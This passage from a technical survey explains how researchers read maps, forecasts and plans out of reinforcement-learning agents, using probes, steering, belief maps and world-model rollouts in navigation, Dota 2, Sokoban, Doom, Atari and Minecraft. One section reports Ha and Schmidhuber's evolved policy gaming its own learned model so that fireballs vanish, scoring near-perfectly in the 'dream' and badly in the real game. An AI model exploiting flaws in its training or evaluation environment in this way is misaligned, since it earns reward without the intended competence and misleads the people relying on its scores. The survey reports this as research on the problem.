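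The clearest evidence that reward alone can produce a map comes from agents that can't see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses while sensing only their own movement. The agents succeeded in 95% of attempts in unfamiliar houses, and a decoder could draw a rough floor plan from their final latent states. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same paths. After an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions depend partly on what the decoder has learned about houses.

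To test whether the memory was useful for navigation, the researchers then copied an agent's final latent state into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same trip. The second agent's routes were 85.0% as efficient as the shortest possible ones, against 62.9% for the first agent, and it took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited. A second agent with a blank memory did 13 points worse than one with the copied memory, so the memory accounts for a little over half the improvement. The rest presumably comes from the second agent's own training.

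The transplant shows that a policy can use the stored information, but not that the first agent used it. To test whether it did, the researchers limited the first agent's memory to its most recent steps. With a memory of one step, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps. The agent therefore relied on information from many steps earlier, though not necessarily in the form of a map.

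The maps also had gaps. Positions the agent had visited on a detour were harder to decode than the rest of its route, which suggests that the network discards information the agent doesn't need to reach the goal. An empty area on a decoded map may therefore be a place the agent has visited. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, perhaps because those agents could navigate by simpler means.

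A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read. Gregor and colleagues suspected that this had happened with their design that stored every past step separately. Its decoder received the network's current state and only a few records retrieved from the store, so it could easily have missed the ones that described a particular building. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, Zhang's linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the small network scored 0.91. The linear result alone would have suggested that the layer held no information about that position.

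*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes that reconstructed a grid world from a language-model agent's activations and identified about 70% of the cells correctly. Accuracy dropped significantly after the agent had reasoned about its next move. The agent may have discarded the layout once it had a plan, or stored it in a form the probes could no longer read.

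## Forecasts and plans read out of agents trained without a world model

Researchers can also train a decoder to predict later events in a game from the agent's latent state. If its forecasts are accurate, the latent state contains information about the future, even if the agent has no world model. That information could be a plan that guides the agent's actions, or it could just reflect that some situations usually lead to certain events.

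### Decoders on OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. A copy of the same recurrent network controls each hero, choosing 7.5 actions per second and about 20,000 per game. The agent learned by playing against itself, with no predefined manoeuvres such as "attack the middle tower". Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether it plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can over the next few seconds.

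The training method gives some reason to doubt that the agent plans. Gradients passed back through the network's memory for only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, so they could not directly train it to store something for use a minute later. But the discount factor was so close to 1 that a reward five minutes away still counted for about 70% of its full value.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders to predict events from the network's latent state, such as a hero reaching a certain part of the map, a hero destroying a tower, or the enemy destroying a friendly building. Other decoders predicted future gold and the rewards for kills. OpenAI blocked the decoders' gradients from reaching the agent, except those from a forecast of the probability of winning, which had a very small weight.

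### A label that crosses slice boundaries

The decoders trained alongside the agent on slices of play 256 steps long, or 34 seconds. A slice often ends before the event that the decoder should predict. Raiman and colleagues therefore used a label that can carry over from one slice to the next:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. If the slice ends before $y_{t+1}$ is available, the decoder's own forecast at the boundary replaces it. The table works through an event at step 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$ to keep the numbers simple.

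| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice includes the event | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Slice ends after step 3, decoder's forecast for step 4 is 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.567 | 0.63 | (0.7) |

The labels in the second row are too low because the forecast of 0.7 is too low. But other slices include the event, and the decoder learns from them to output 1 in that situation. As its forecasts at the boundaries improve, the labels for earlier steps improve too. Value functions learn about distant rewards in the same way.

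If a second tower fell at step 5, the label at step 4 would still be 1, because the formula takes the larger of the two terms. Rewards add up, so their labels use a sum instead, $y_t = \gamma y_{t+1} + x_t$.

The actual discount factor was $1 - 1/900$ per step, so the label is 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. The decoder's output depends on both how likely an event is and how soon it will come. A 50% chance of an attack in 30 seconds should produce an output of 0.39, and so should an attack that is certain to come in just under two minutes. Berner and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the forecasts for buildings are not calibrated probabilities.

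### Forecasts during matches

Raiman and colleagues used 1,000 games of self-play to test decoders for agents from different points in training. They turned each output into a yes-or-no forecast using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games, and scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed events. Forecasts of the team's own attacks stopped improving about 10,000 versions into training, but forecasts of enemy attacks improved until the end, at version 56,000. Decoders for later agents also made their first correct forecast of an event earlier. Early correct forecasts are only informative alongside the F1 scores, because a decoder that constantly predicted attacks would make them too.

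For the matches against OG, the researchers drew the forecasts on the game's map. A red line connected a hero to an enemy building it was predicted to attack within 60 seconds, and a green line connected it to a place it was predicted to reach in that time. In the first game, red lines pointed to the towers in the middle of the map. After 55 seconds, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the lines also reached towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked the base towers 29 seconds later.

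Other forecasts changed or were wrong. In the second game, the lines pointed to a tower at the top of the map. 27 seconds later, as the team approached that tower, the lines also pointed to one on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend, and the forecast of a further attack disappeared. In another scene, the decoder predicted a hero's death during a chase, but the hero narrowly escaped.

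Berner and colleagues describe a less obvious case from the first game. Two heroes attacked the bottom tower, and their forecasts of helping to destroy it rose. When OG's heroes chased them away, the forecasts fell to zero. Half a minute later, the tower still fell to the small computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each team. The low forecasts were correct because they concerned only whether each hero would take part, but a viewer who took them as forecasts of the tower's fall would have counted them as errors.

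The win-probability output is easier to read because it has no discount. Its training label in the last slice of a game is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. In any earlier slice, the label is the decoder's own forecast at the end of that slice. OpenAI (2018) displayed the output at a public match that year. After the teams had chosen their heroes, the output was 95% for the first game and 76.2% for the second, and OpenAI Five won both. For the third game, the audience chose weak heroes for OpenAI Five. The output started at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, and OpenAI Five lost.

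Three results are too few to test whether such percentages are accurate. The forecast also came from games against copies of the agent, so the 95% chance might not hold against people. Human observers had thought the first match-up was about even.

### A plan or a regularity

Raiman and colleagues regard the forecasts as evidence that OpenAI Five plans attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. But a decoder could make the same forecasts from the current state of the game, even if the agent had no plan. For example, when five healthy heroes walk together towards a weak tower in self-play, they usually attack it, so a decoder can learn to predict the attack from their positions and health. The latent state must contain this information anyway, because the agent needs it to play.

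The cancelled forecasts also fit both explanations. When a defender appears, an agent with a plan may abandon it, but an agent that only reacts from moment to moment also becomes less likely to attack. The researchers could have trained another decoder on the current observation alone. If it had forecast attacks equally well, the latent state would have added nothing. To test whether the agent acts on the information, they could have edited the state so that the decoder predicted an attack on a different tower, then checked whether the heroes went there. Neither paper on OpenAI Five reports these tests.

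### Plans drawn on a Sokoban board

Researchers have carried out both tests in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. The tests used DRC, an agent with no world model that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels at every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick.

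Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes for two concepts. "Agent Approach Direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. "Box Push Direction" is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game.

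The main probes were linear and read only the latent state's 32 numbers at one square. They did far better than probes given the raw board, a comparison missing from the OpenAI Five study. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but barely helped the latent-state probes. Evidently the agent had combined information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerned.

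Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes one was missing or wrong. Routes for boxes contained fewer mistakes than routes for the agent. Over successive ticks, the arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, and then changed to a longer route that worked. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows in their examples switched to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only some of the examples.

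The researchers designed these levels to make the plans easy to see, so the drawings don't show how often the agent revises a plan. But they show much more than the lines in Dota 2, because a viewer can follow the whole route and check whether it would solve the level.

### Steering the agent

To test whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added a probe's direction for a chosen answer, $w_k$, to the latent state at particular squares:

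$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the direction for "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives averages over five sets of probes on 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe direction | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random |
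|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions worked much better than random ones, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes read. But the random directions had surprisingly high success rates, which varied so widely that some of these directions must have worked quite often.

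Steering could also make the agent play better. In another 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto that target blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The agent failed all 200. After the researchers added an arrow into the corridor, or one that pushed the box out of the way, the agent solved levels it had failed. The effect depended on the layer, and in layer 2, editing only the box's arrow worked no better than adding a random vector.

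### Probes that predict well but steer badly

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on their own DRC agent. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and edited only the square where the agent, box or target currently was. Their edit is the smallest change to the latent state $h$ that raises the probe's score for the desired answer to a chosen level $\alpha$:

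$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's direction. If the score is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. In the "best case", the researchers tried every alternative direction except pushes that would obviously trap a box, and counted a success if any worked.

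| Prediction | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box probe predicted over 90% of pushes up to 50 steps ahead, and editing its answer often changed what the agent did. The agent-direction probe also predicted well, so a display of its arrows would look like a plan and usually turn out to be correct, but editing its answer rarely changed the agent's behaviour. It is unclear whether editing the OpenAI Five forecasts would often change what those agents did.

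Bush and colleagues steered the agent's own path in over 90% of their levels. They edited many squares, repeated the edits at every step and used levels with a workable alternative route. In the difficult levels, most of the board still contained the original plan after an edit. When the edits stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

### Thinking steps and pacing

If the arrows are a plan that the agent is still working out, more computation should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' forecasts became more accurate over these ticks. In levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, longer corridors required more computation. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors (2 squares), but three for the longest (14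 squares). One would expect this if the plan grows backwards from the far end a few squares at a time.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7% on medium-difficulty levels. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The probe also helped explain why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. It had apparently learned to do this to gain time to plan. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in other games, so the plan was less developed than usual. During the circle, the score improved faster than usual, by 0.96 percentage points per step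 rather than 0.60. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

### From probes to single channels

The two groups disagree about how the agent forms a plan. Bush and colleagues think it searches by generating and evaluating routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several plans at once and compares their values, though they had low confidence in this result.

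Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the network's weights. They found that single channels contain the plan, so probes weren't necessary. One channel, for example, is active at the squares from which a box will move right. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels "path channels" and could not interpret 21 of the others.

Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels only partly explains the difference, because erasing 37 random path channels still reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels also steered the agent more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had also given weight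 to channels merely correlated with the plan. Part of the remaining shortfall arose because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

In a "right" channel, some weights extend a route by copying activity from each square to the one on its right, where a box pushed right would end up. Other weights extend routes backwards from targets or round corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes start from the same box, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

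The agent can therefore represent competing routes at the same time, which the earlier study had not found. It also contains part of a world model, since its weights encode where a box goes when pushed, though nobody trained it to predict this. The main analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same kinds of weights in four others. As a further check, they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger, and an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

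### The future states behind a Q-value

Sokoban suits this approach because the network has a position for every square of the board. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) instead recorded an agent's expectations as it learned. They used Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a Q-value for every action in every state.

A Q-value can't show which future the agent expects. Yau and colleagues give an example in which the agent starts in a state where "up" leads to one junction and "down" to another, with no reward for either move. At each junction, one exit gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Both first moves have a value of 2, so it's impossible to tell from the value of the starting state alone which junction the agent expects to reach. They conclude that no method applied after training can recover the expected future in general.

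Their solution is to keep a second table, $H(s,a)$, which they call a belief map. For each state and action, it contains the expected number of later visits to every state-action pair, with distant visits discounted. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

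Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ marks the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The Q-learning rule is identical except that it has the reward in place of the marker. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results always gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a')$$

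Suppose the agent takes an exit with a reward of 2 for the first time, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The Q-value rises from 0 to 1, and the map's entry for that exit rises from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying the entry by the reward gives the Q-value, 0.5 × 2 = 1. A fully learned exit with a reward of 1 also has a Q-value of 1, but its entry in the map is 1. The agent has to build the map while it learns the Q-values, because a Q-value alone doesn't distinguish a half-learned large reward from a fully learned small one.

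Recording where the finished agent goes as it plays on would instead show what it does now, which may differ from what its values are based on. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. The agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. In a taxi game, they compared the maps for the best and second-best actions. Sometimes these showed two equally good routes, and in one case the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

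The map includes everything the agent expects, whether or not it is the purpose of the action, although Yau and colleagues call its contents "intended outcomes". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention more narrowly. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, a blackjack agent that draws a card knows it may go bust. Guaranteeing that it would also go bust if it stopped wouldn't make stopping more attractive, so the agent expects that it may go bust but doesn't intend to.

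The method also scales poorly. The taxi game has only 500 states and six actions, but a complete set of maps has 3,000 × 3,000 entries, or 9 million. Neural networks can approximate the maps for larger problems, but they start from random weights, so the maps are no longer guaranteed to match the Q-values.

### Predicting the next five actions

Predicting what an agent will do next may not require reading its latent state. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared two approaches in Sokoban. One trains a predictor on the agent's internal computations. The other runs the agent's policy in a learned world model (a closed-loop rollout) and gives the result to the predictor. In the first task, the predictors had to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In the second,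 they had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps.

Chung and colleagues tested four agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model, DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning. Access to MuZero's most-explored sequence of future moves raised the accuracy of predicting its next five actions from 40% to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. MuZero could still depart from its plan, because it searches again before every move.

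Access to the latent states of DRC and IMPALA improved action forecasts only moderately. The states might contain plans, or they might describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is enough to account for IMPALA's gain, since IMPALA doesn't seem to plan. Without the Sokoban interventions, then, the similar gain for DRC would be weak evidence that it plans. The latent states didn't improve forecasts about the blue square, which had no effect on reward, so these agents would have gained little by representing it.

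Running DRC and IMPALA in the world model gave even better forecasts than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was almost perfect and the agents behaved in it nearly as they did in the real game. These forecasts are not evidence that the agents themselves predict anything, since the same method would work for an agent that only reacts to the current screen.

Chung and colleagues made the world model worse in three ways. They made it much smaller, replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displayed the character up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts based on explicit plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation, while the results for the blue square were mixed. A planner can choose sensible moves as long as its model predicts rewards and values well, but a simulated agent must react to the images its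 model predicts. One sequence predicted by the small model showed the character pushing a box through a wall, and the blue square had disappeared.

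## Future frames drawn by the agent's own world model

OpenAI Five and the Sokoban agents trained without a world model, so researchers had to add decoders and probes to get forecasts out of them. Other agents learn a world model and train their policy on its predictions. A decoder can turn those predictions into images, so a person can watch the game as the model predicts it. Errors in these predictions may also cause the policy to learn the wrong behaviour.

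### From real frames to a predicted frame

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent. Its latent state consists of a memory $h_t$, which summarises the past, and a code $z_t$ for the current frame. Drawing a future frame takes three steps.

1. The model receives a few real frames. At each one it updates its memory, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and an encoder computes the code from the memory and the frame, $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$.
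2. The real frames stop and only the actions continue. The memory update stays the same, but another network now has to guess each code from the memory alone, $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$.
3. A decoder draws a frame from the memory and the guessed code, $\hat o_t = D(h_t, \hat z_t)$.

Researchers call $q$ the posterior and $p$ the prior. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts this kind of model for testing agents, explains that the posterior uses the current observation and the prior does not. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five real frames of a 3D maze and the full list of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames, the last of which depends on 45 successive predictions.

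DreamerV3 trains its policy on predicted sequences of 16 latent states without decoding them into images, so the predicted frames are only for people to look at.

A world model can draw very different pictures of the same scene depending on its input. Suppose a display shows step 10 of a recording in which a CoinRun character runs towards a saw and jumps over it.

| Display | Real frames the model receives | Source of the actions | Content of the picture |
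|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 to 10 | The recording | What the latent state retains of frame 10 |
| One-step prediction | 1 to 9 | The recording | Frame 9 with one small change |
| Open-loop rollout | 1 to 5 | The recording | The predicted result of the recorded actions |
| Closed-loop rollout | 1 to 5 | The policy, reacting to each prediction | A new game that may differ from the recording |

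If the model places the saw slightly too far to the right, the character in the open-loop rollout still jumps at the recorded moment and may land on the saw. In the closed-loop rollout, the policy can make the character jump later and clear it. The resulting frames won't match the recording, but they may still correctly show what would happen if the saw were there. One can therefore compare an open-loop rollout with the recording frame by frame, but must check a closed-loop rollout against the rules of the game.

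One-step predictions are the easiest to overrate, because a model that copied the previous frame would get most pixels right. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) uses "dreaming" only for predictions that build on frames the model has already generated.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's dream of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts of their world model separately, using 10,000 games of random play. For the fireball game, which is based on Doom, an autoencoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers, and its decoder draws the frame again from them. A recurrent network then predicts the next code. For each number in that code it outputs a mixture of five bell curves:

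$$p(z_{t+1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

A mixture of bell curves suits events that either happen or don't. If a monster may or may not fire, a single bell curve would put much of its probability on something in between, such as half a fireball. Repeatedly sampling a code and feeding it back into the model gives a playable version of the game that needs no game software. The episode ends if the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%.

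The policy is a weighted sum of the code and the recurrent network's memory, with 1,088 weights. An evolutionary algorithm tried many sets of weights inside this "dream" and favoured those that kept the agent alive longest. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

The early policies that kept the monsters from firing could also make a fireball vanish as it began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy had access to the recurrent network's entire memory, which is like letting a player see the internal state of the game engine. Evolution could therefore find movements that pushed the memory into states where the model predicted no fireballs. Those states were unlike the training data, so the model had never learned what should happen in them.

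To make such tricks harder, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted the randomness of the dream with a temperature, $\tau$. It changes the weights of the mixture and also widens or narrows each bell curve:

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j^{1/\tau}}$$

For example, suppose the model gives a 10% chance that a monster fires. At a temperature of 1.3, the chance rises to 16%. At 0.5 it falls to 1.2%, and at 0.1 to less than one in a billion. The table shows the average scores and standard deviations of policies trained at different temperatures.

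| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The policies with nearly perfect scores in the dream scored slightly worse in the real game than random play. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the dream didn't fire whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. At 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the agent scored higher in the game than in the dream. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the agent learned less, although its scores also varied less.

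Anyone who knows that monsters are supposed to fire would see the problem at 0.1 by watching the decoded frames. A viewer would find it much harder to tell from the frames that 1.15 is a better setting than 1.00. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell only by testing the policies in the real game.

### How Dreamer's losses shape the picture

DreamerV3 trains its encoder, memory and decoder together by minimising a sum of three losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$:

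$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1,\ D_{KL}\left[\operatorname{sg}(q)\,\Vert\, p\right]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1,\ D_{KL}\left[q\,\Vert\,\operatorname{sg}(p)\right]\right)$$

The prediction loss trains the model to redraw the frame and to predict the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. The other two losses measure the gap between the code computed with the frame and the guess made without it. In the dynamics loss, the stop-gradient operator sg holds the code fixed, so training moves the guess towards the code. The representation loss uses sg to hold the guess fixed instead, so training makes the code easier to guess.

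These aims conflict. Redrawing the frame requires detail, but unpredictable detail, such as leaves moving at random, makes the code harder to guess, so the decoded picture is a compromise. Hafner and colleagues note that earlier models needed a different balance for 3D scenes full of irrelevant detail than for games in which a single pixel can matter. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for both, partly because its formulas do not penalise a divergence below 1. For example, the encoder might assign a probability of 100% to a saw having come into view. If the guess was 50%, the divergence is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and is not penalised. If the guess was 10%, the divergence is 2.3 and both losses apply.

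### Several futures from one frame

IRIS makes frames out of tokens, much as a language model makes sentences. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) trained an autoencoder to compress each frame into 16 tokens from a learned vocabulary of fixed size. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, taking into account those it has already predicted. The policy trains on frames decoded from these tokens, so a viewer of an IRIS rollout sees the same images that the policy acts on, which isn't true of Dreamer.

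Every frame the world model generates is a random sample. Micheli and colleagues started IRIS four times from the same frame of the fighting game Kung-Fu Master, in which only the player was visible. Each rollout produced different kinds and numbers of opponents. All four were reasonable, because nothing in the frame indicated who would come next. But someone who saw only one rollout might conclude that the model assigned a high probability to the opponent in it. To estimate the probability of each kind of opponent, one would have to run perhaps 100 rollouts and count how often each kind appears.

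Dreamer also samples its codes. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer learns a distribution over latent states but follows only one sampled sequence at a time. The paper's change to this process improved the score by 4.5% in a simple game of tag.

A single rollout is more informative when there is only one likely future. Micheli and colleagues gave IRIS the first two frames of a real Pong game and the actions that followed. IRIS, which had trained on only 120 games, reproduced the ball's path, both paddles and the score change after a point in an open-loop rollout. However, this is one selected sequence, and Lu and colleagues later saw the ball disappear in closed-loop rollouts of Pong.

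Rollouts can also leave out parts of the game that the agent has rarely reached. To finish the first level of Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and then return to it from the bottom of the screen. The IRIS agent rarely did this, so its world model had little data on later levels and simulated them poorly. Because the policy trained only inside the model, it could not train properly on those levels. In Krull, where the stages change more often, IRIS simulated the different levels well.

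### Blurred and flickering frames

DIAMOND starts each new frame as random noise and removes the noise in three steps. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, trained it by adding noise to real frames and asking the network $D$ to restore them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert D(\tilde o_{t+1},\, o_{\le t},\, a_{\le t}) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde o_{t+1}$ is the noisy version of the next frame. In practice the network receives only the last few frames and actions.

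Many predicted frames are blurred because the models are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be white (1) or black (0). Predicting either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives 0.25. If a boxer may step left or right, the best prediction by this measure is a faint boxer in both places, a frame that would never appear in the game.

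Alonso and colleagues use the game Boxing to show how the number of denoising steps affects a predicted frame. When DIAMOND removed all the noise in one step, the opponent was blurred because its movements were unpredictable. The agent's own boxer stayed sharp because the model was given the agent's action. With several steps, the opponent became sharp too, since each step moves the frame closer to one of the possible outcomes. The sharper frame hides the uncertainty that the blur revealed, even though it predicts the opponent's movements no better.

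Blur can also come from compression, and reconstructing a real frame helps identify the cause. If the opponent is blurred in the reconstruction too, the code or the decoder has lost detail. If the blur appears only in predictions, uncertainty about the future is the more likely cause.

Errors can also build up as the model uses its own frames as input. Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND's method with an older one that learns to predict the added noise. When a frame is almost pure noise, the older network can do well by copying its input, which teaches it little about the frame. With ten or fewer steps per frame, its rollouts of Breakout soon stopped looking like the game. DIAMOND's network learns to predict the clean frame when there is a lot of noise, and its rollouts remained stable for 1,000 frames.

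Predicted frames can also flicker. In four consecutive frames of Asterix drawn by IRIS, an enemy turned into a reward, back into an enemy and into a reward again. The bricks and score in Breakout also changed for no reason, as did the small rewards on the road in Road Runner. DIAMOND, trained on the same 100,000 frames per game, made none of these errors in the frames shown. IRIS got only a few pixels wrong, but a policy that trains on such frames gets conflicting signals about what to avoid.

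The DIAMOND agent did better than the IRIS agent in all three games, scoring 3,699 points against 854 in Asterix, for example. But it did much worse in two other games, Demon Attack (288 against 2,034) and Battle Zone (4,702 against 13,074). Cleaner frames may therefore help, but they don't guarantee a better agent.

Alonso and colleagues also trained the model on 87 hours of recorded human play from the shooting game Counter-Strike, with no agent involved, and let people play inside it. When a player walked up to a wall, the model could lose track of the surroundings and draw a new weapon or a different part of the map. Players could also jump again in mid-air, which is impossible in the real game. People in the recordings had rarely tried this, so the training data had few examples showing that a second jump does nothing.

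### People playing inside Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses play inside the model as a test. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game. An autoencoder compresses each frame, and during training it learns to fill in missing patches that cover up to 90% of the image. A transformer then predicts the next compressed frame by removing noise in four steps. It uses up to the last 9.6 seconds of play and runs at 21 frames per second, slightly faster than the game.

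Two design choices make Dreamer 4's predicted frames more trustworthy. First, the agent's task, such as "mine a diamond", can affect the predicted frames only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the model might draw a diamond simply because players with that task often found one. Second, to avoid overoptimistic predictions, the developers trained the frame predictions on ordinary play, without the extra examples of success that they used to train the policy.

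In the test, a person received a starting frame and a task, then tried to complete the task inside the model with a mouse and keyboard. This is a closed-loop rollout with a human in place of the policy. The tasks included digging a pit, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, another model of Minecraft, but none in the smaller version or in a model called Lucid.

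One task was to build a wall three blocks wide and three high. In Oasis, large structures that the player had never built appeared after the first few blocks. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion". Such frames don't show the consequences of what the player did, but they may look much like typical recordings, because people who place a few blocks often go on to build something. A comparison with recordings may therefore miss the error, whereas a person can expose it by deliberately stopping or doing something unusual.

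The test was small, and the developers chose the tasks and scored each one only as completed or not. It also showed that Dreamer 4 keeps the scene consistent only within the 9.6 seconds it can take into account, and that inventory items are sometimes unclear or change by themselves.

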